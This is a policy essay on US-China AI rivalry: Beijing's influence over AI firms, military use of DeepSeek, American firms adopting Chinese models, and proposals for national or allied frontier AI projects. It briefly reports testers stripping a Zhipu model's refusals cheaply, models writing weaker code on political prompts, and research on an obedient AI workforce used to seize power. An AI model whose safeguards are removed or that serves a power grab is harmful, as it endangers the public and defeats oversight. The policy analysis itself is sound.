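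Even in China, state direction may be weaker when a technology is uncertain and a few firms dominate it. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey, cites research on green industry in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, which found that governments under these conditions tended to let industry lead and offered it open-ended support.

**Party influence.** Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. The laws alone don't show how often officials use these powers. WireScreen counted only seven Party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, mostly officials and laboratory directors. That is weak evidence of independence, since the government can also pressure founders who aren't members.

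**Travel and foreign deals.** In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such instructions are usually unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how many people they cover. Government decisions on foreign acquisitions are easier to track. In spring 2026, China's planning agency blocked the foreign acquisition of Manus, which develops AI agents. Regulators have also pressured companies whose holding companies are abroad. The start-up StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same.

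Beijing therefore seems most able to block actions, such as a share sale, a foreign takeover or a chatbot's answer. There is less evidence that it tells DeepSeek or Moonshot what to invent.

### Does civilian AI reach the Chinese military?

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, so the government clearly wants this to happen. How far it has happened at particular developers is disputed.

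The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that American officials largely misunderstand the policy, and that the companies developing China's most advanced models are all civilian, with few or no military links. The best evidence against this is in Chinese military purchasing records. In July 2026, a tender for a cyber training facility required the contractor to integrate DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A separate military project called for four Chinese companies' models to be installed on an isolated network.

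These tenders show that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models, but not that the company helped it, because anyone can download the weights. Better evidence of a close relationship would be a contract with DeepSeek, a model trained specially for the military or early access to unreleased weights. The open release also gives DeepSeek less power over military use than Anthropic had, because DeepSeek cannot cut off access to weights that have already been downloaded.

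State ownership does not reliably predict which companies the US government distrusts. In February 2025, Zhipu was the only one of the five leading start-ups on a US restriction list, though government bodies own only 4.9 per cent of it, far less than the 18.1 per cent WireScreen traced at Moonshot. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its own list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

### An Oxford study of American suspicion

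In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) asks why American officials stopped trying to separate civilian from military buyers in China. Earlier work on distinguishing civilian from military uses mostly looks at the technology itself. Kot argues that the country matters too, because the same chip looks more dangerous where the government can easily direct companies and the army shares an industrial base with them.

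The thesis is a single case study in two parts. The first part traces how China's government relates to business and how its civilian and military industries mix. Under Mao, defence needs dominated a planned economy. Private companies later grew, but the state kept formal and informal ways to direct them, and Xi's policies have tied the sectors together more closely. The second part follows American export controls from the Cold War embargo, through later trade liberalisation, to the chip restrictions of October 2022. It also counts the Chinese organisations on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist that began in 1997.

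Kot uses process tracing, which means looking for evidence of each step between a suspected cause and its effect. From the 1990s, Washington approved exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. This worked only if officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. As they lost confidence in their ability to do so, they blacklisted more companies and eventually restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China.

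The explanation is plausible, but one case cannot rule out the alternatives, and Kot warns that the study's design limits how far the argument applies elsewhere. China also became richer and militarily stronger over the same period, and advanced chips became far more important. American officials might have tightened controls for those reasons even if China's civilian and military sectors had remained clearly separate. Those who already wanted tighter controls also had a motive to stress military–civil fusion. In January 2026, after Kot finished the study, the US government became more willing to allow sales of H200 chips to China, although nothing suggests that Chinese companies had become easier to distinguish from the military. The theory may explain the long-term tightening of controls better than it explains sudden changes in policy.

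### What if each government assumes the worst?

Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 large data centres and 10 do significant military work. If American negotiators could identify those 10, they could ask for limits on them alone, but if they assume that every Chinese company serves the army, they will ask for limits on all 100. Beijing might then reasonably conclude from the demands on 90 civilian sites that Washington wants to hold back China's economy.

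A Chinese official could make the same mistake about American companies. The US military has used Claude in a war, the NSA can test new models before release, and the government owns shares in dozens of companies. An official who saw only these facts might treat every American data centre as a military site and miss that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

Overestimating state control also affects how the United States would respond to a violation. If a Chinese start-up secretly broke an agreed limit on training, Washington would probably blame Beijing even if Beijing knew nothing about it. The risk of being blamed would give Beijing a good reason to supervise its companies closely. But overestimating state control would also make an accident more dangerous, because an American official who believes that Chinese companies act only on orders would see a company's runaway AI agent as an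 attack.

In September 2026, US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Knowing about the campaigns is a weaker charge than directing them. If the government only tolerated distillation, it would have to start policing developers to keep a promise to stop it, whereas it could simply call off campaigns it had ordered.

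### American companies that use Chinese models

American businesses have meanwhile adopted Chinese open-weight models without waiting for either government to decide whether they should. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined three companies in a November report. All three had legal access to the models, since federal law does not generally stop private companies from using them.

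| Company | What it uses | What the committees learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Airbnb** | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day; another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| **Anysphere**, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Composer 2, built on a Moonshot model | The origin became public only after an outside developer identified it |
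| **DoorDash** | 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Replacing one embedded model could take six months; most others could go almost at once |

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its models on American servers, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. It also means there may be no payment or export for officials to trace. The chairmen say Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the leading repository of open models over the preceding year, but downloads don't measure regular use.

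Chinese models attract American companies mostly for commercial reasons. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reported that Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap". The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese laboratories have also used American models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many of them first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

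The chairmen see China's free AI models as a strategy to make the world depend on Chinese technology. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investors help developers keep operating despite heavy losses. But a company with few customers abroad has reasons to give models away even without a government plan.

The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is partly right, because models can be harder to find than radio equipment. A company can rename a model and build it into another product, as Anysphere did. But DoorDash's answers suggest that most uses would be far easier to replace than a mobile network. Beijing also gets less leverage from a model already on an American server, because it cannot switch the model off. It could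 restrict newer models, and has reportedly considered doing so for overseas customers.

Chinese models pose security risks even if Beijing never gives their developers an order. Researchers found that some wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and testers reduced its refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

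The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also want suppliers to disclose which models their products contain. These measures could protect sensitive systems, but neither government can recall weights already public, so neither could promise the other that Zhipu's model would become unavailable.

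## Would state-run development make cooperation easier?

The American and Chinese governments can block much of what their developers do, but neither is known to run its own frontier laboratory. Some writers want the US government to take over frontier development, partly because a government with a single project could promise a rival that it would show restraint, and then keep that promise. Critics reply that such a project would look like a bid for military dominance and make rivals race harder.

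### From emergency orders to an international laboratory

| Option | What governments would gain | What companies would keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency powers** | First call on companies' work, and perhaps on their chips | Ownership and most decisions about research |
| **Single national project** | Direction of frontier research, access to the models and a veto over their use | Ownership, and paid work as contractors |
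| **Full nationalisation** | Ownership and everything else | Nothing |
| **Allied public–private partnership** | Much the same as a national project, with allies paying a share | Part of the profits, and work on smaller models |
| **International laboratory** | Joint control by several states, possibly including rivals | Depends on the design |

**Emergency powers** already exist in the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the president can make companies accept defence contracts and allocate scarce supplies and facilities. By claiming most of the available compute for a government project, a president might in effect ban large training runs elsewhere. It is unclear whether courts would allow this without a new law. In 1952, the Supreme Court made President Truman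 return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

**A single national project** has official support. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something similar that year in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily between late 2026 and 2028, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. In his scenario, the companies could stay private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing does. In early December 2026 the labs were still competing with one another, though his forecast runs to 2028.

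The journalist Spencer Ackerman demands **full nationalisation**. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not hold. Some readers took this for a bailout, because France had paid its industrialists heavily when it nationalised their companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and proposed the Defense Production Act as the means. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and at market prices that would cost trillions of dollars.

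Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an **allied partnership**. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) rejects nationalisation as too expensive and too likely to end in court.

**An international laboratory** is often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre, whose members pooled money for machines that few could have afforded alone. Belfield cites discussions of the idea going back to Fischer and Wenger in 2019. CERN has included geopolitical adversaries, but Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese frontier project is "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has much more military value than particle physics and each side could steal from the other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps considers AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible.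 A laboratory that did only safety research would expose fewer secrets, but it would give its members no control over anyone's training runs.

### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner imagines a government that gets ambiguous safety results during very rapid progress and has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. If the labs are private, each has to agree to the delay and trust its competitors to keep to it. The head of a single government project could order the delay and would already have the test results. The same official could also promise China the delay without needing antitrust clearance or the companies' consent.

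A single project would also end the commercial race at home. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives evidence that this race already lowers standards. Around 2023, developers sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

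A developer that pauses also gains little safety if a rival has stolen its model weights and carries on. *Securing Model Weights*, a RAND study that Belfield uses, defines five levels of protection, the top two meant to stop determined states. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs. Anthropic has since claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. That is hard to confirm from public evidence, but Aschenbrenner makes the weaker and plausible claim that no company can withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign without government help.

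A government could also design its project so that stopping is a real option. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea, but proposes safeguards in case it happens. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or refuse each new training run. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and worried researchers could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case. Other teams would prepare for diplomacy with rivals and develop ways to verify an agreement. Urgent warnings would go directly to top officials through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American intelligence alert system that, in its first year, cut the time alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

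### The case against

Belfield argues that a rival unable to win a race against an American national project would have three choices: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten measures such as cyberattacks, blockades or strikes. Aschenbrenner's description of such a project would encourage the third, since even a Chinese official who did not assume the worst could find it alarming. He calls the project "integrally a defense project" and wants it to stop Russia, North Korea and Iran from using superintelligence of their own to threaten the world.

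Secrecy would make matters worse. Kreps thinks uncertainty about what a rival can do is more dangerous than the capability itself, and hopes that published test results and visible data centres will reduce that uncertainty. A state project would publish much less. Secrecy also hides mistakes from the government that makes them. Belfield blames secrecy for part of the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" panics, when American officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces and built more weapons in response.

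The objection about concentration of power would matter even if no rival existed. In the same collection, James Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a head of state or project leader might build an AI workforce loyal to one person and use it to seize power. Aschenbrenner sees the greater danger in private control, arguing that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, while courts, Congress and military tradition have restrained the armed forces for centuries. But one of his examples of restraint is generals who refuse illegal orders, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that check, whoever controlled it. A single project would also remove the competing labs that might resist.

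In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, whereas officials who own AI systems have to choose the firms and technical approaches themselves. He applies this economic argument to both "hard" nationalisation and "soft" versions such as equity stakes, and adds that state ownership endangers free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

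A less innovative state laboratory could also make diplomacy harder, though Thierer is not writing about arms control. If American progress slowed while China's did not, Washington would probably become less willing to accept a limit. Someone who wants AI to slow down might still welcome such a laboratory.

### Belfield's partnership in detail

The partnership is the last of four institutions in Belfield's plan. First, national regulators would demand risk assessments before the largest training runs, audit data centres and eventually decide on risky releases. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny the best chips to countries outside the agency. Finally, the partnership would carry out the largest training runs.

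Its members would be the United States and allied democracies: Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries such as France and the Netherlands. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the leading American developers would take part as companies. Belfield models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more got earlier access and more technology. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

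The partnership would use access to chips to bring developers in. It would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, chip companies would sell each new generation first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. Private training runs would still be allowed, but developers outside the partnership would have to use older chips. Finished models would either stay on central servers or go to licensed companies and agencies in member countries, much as an enrichment plant supplies fuel to power stations.

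Belfield ranks the partnership against a private and a purely national project, with 1 as the best score.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to fuel a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. They are still striking because Belfield wants more state involvement, yet ranks a purely national project below private ones on racing, peace and misuse. The allied project ranks first on five qualities but last on feasibility, and it could reassure others only if it were set up.

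Belfield expected that a single computing cluster would eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would have required even the richest companies to stake everything on it. Five companies now plan to spend that much between them in a single year, so the United States needs its allies' money less than he thought. It still needs TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

Belfield gives two reasons why the partnership might draw China towards restraint. First, an American president would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to go along with it. Second, the partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this on to Beijing. In time, the partnership could become the main site for arms control inspections. Karl Mueller, another contributor to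 the collection, similarly suggests that an alliance without China might reassure Beijing if the allies seemed likely to moderate American intentions.

This depends on the allies having some power, and Belfield gives them little. He expects Washington to reject any voting system that could produce gridlock or outvote it, so allies would mostly be consulted, with the right to complain or leave. The clusters would be on American soil under American guard. Limiting the allies' power in this way makes the plan acceptable to Washington, but it also removes much of what might reassure Beijing. Belfield also describes chips that could help, because they start a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. If Britain and Japan held two of the required keys, Washington would need their consent for such a run, but it might refuse the arrangement for that reason.

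The partnership could also push China into a race. It would preserve the chip restrictions and aim for a "clear lead", which Belfield values because a leader with time to spare can be careful, but China would be behind and would not have that time. The partnership would offer chips in return for inspections only to third countries, since Belfield wants to keep China from competing at the frontier. China would get information and perhaps inspections, but no share in the technology.

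Countries outside the club might also cooperate less. Advocates of wider exports told Winter-Levy that India and the United Arab Emirates could stop cooperating on AI safety if Washington cut their access to chips and models. Belfield thinks American allies might threaten to build a rival project if Washington excluded them, though he doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American military protection to do it.

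### Would rivals fear a state project more?

Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by a private lab. If so, an American lead would frighten them less under private ownership than after a government takeover. Kreps, however, sees a danger in companies' independence from the state, because a company acting for its own reasons could set off a crisis that no government intended.

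Ownership may matter less than either side assumes. Washington's treatment of Zhipu and Moonshot suggests that it reacts less to who owns a Chinese company than to what it thinks the company will do for the Chinese government. If Beijing judges American labs the same way, it already has reason to worry about the ones whose models the US military uses.

Fearon doubts that AGI would bring the military dominance that rivals fear. A country facing an AGI-enabled opponent could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, move its missiles at random or smuggle bombs into the opponent's territory. The attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If he is right, a crash programme would help the United States less than Aschenbrenner hopes, and the threat to China would be smaller than Belfield fears. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe.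 Announcing a new Manhattan Project would oversell AGI, which he advises the side that is ahead not to do.

If the United States created a national project and China's military AI work continued at the same pace, the critics would have been wrong about the danger. If China instead moved its best developers into secret laboratories, that would be strong evidence against the view that a single American decision-maker would make a deal easier.

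### Could a government run a frontier laboratory well?

Even Aschenbrenner is "not confident" that a government project would be competent. He recalls that the first American committee on uranium gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, after months of delay, and ignored a British finding that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project later succeeded, but the Pentagon's AI centre struggled to compete for staff with companies that were already ahead of it, a problem wartime officials did not face.

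Tighter security could make a laboratory worse at research. Belfield describes measures such as windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, vetting of finances and private lives, and rules that often exclude foreigners. Many researchers would leave under these conditions. State control does not always prevent theft either. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, and the NSA lost control of one of its hacking tools.

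Thierer's objection is weaker against a project that hires the existing companies than against one that replaces them. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the US government in the Second World War and later applied what it learned to airliners. If a government-directed team kept most of its researchers and built models close to the best private ones, that would be good evidence against his objection. A theft of weights from a government site would damage Aschenbrenner's case more than slow progress would, because he thinks security alone is enough to justify the project.

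### Would the government want restraint?

A government can more easily order restraint in a state-run project, but this helps only if it wants to. Belfield is optimistic because a country suffers from the accidents its laboratory causes, while a company can leave much of the damage to others. Brundage counters that during the Cold War the Soviet Union had complete control of its biological weapons laboratories and still blatantly violated the treaty that banned such weapons.

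The American record in 2026 gives little reason to expect that state-run development would make cooperation easier. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails even as several companies' leaders backed a slowdown, and the June order against Anthropic limited who could use its models but did not restrict what it developed next. The commission that proposed a national project wanted it for "racing".

Owning the project might also change what the government wants. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a government with five private developers wants to keep an agreement, and a 77 per cent chance that all five comply if it does. The chance of compliance is then about 46 per cent. A single state project that obeys the government 95 per cent of the time would beat that only if the government's chance of wanting to comply stayed above about 49 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that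 a fairly modest drop in willingness, from 60 to 49 per cent, would cancel a large gain in control. A government that had spent trillions on winning, and promised voters that it would, could easily become that much less willing to comply.

The clearest test would be whether a government paused its own project because of worrying safety results while a rival was close behind. A pause would force the sceptics to reconsider. But a government that took control of the labs and then shortened their safety tests would be continuing the companies' race itself.
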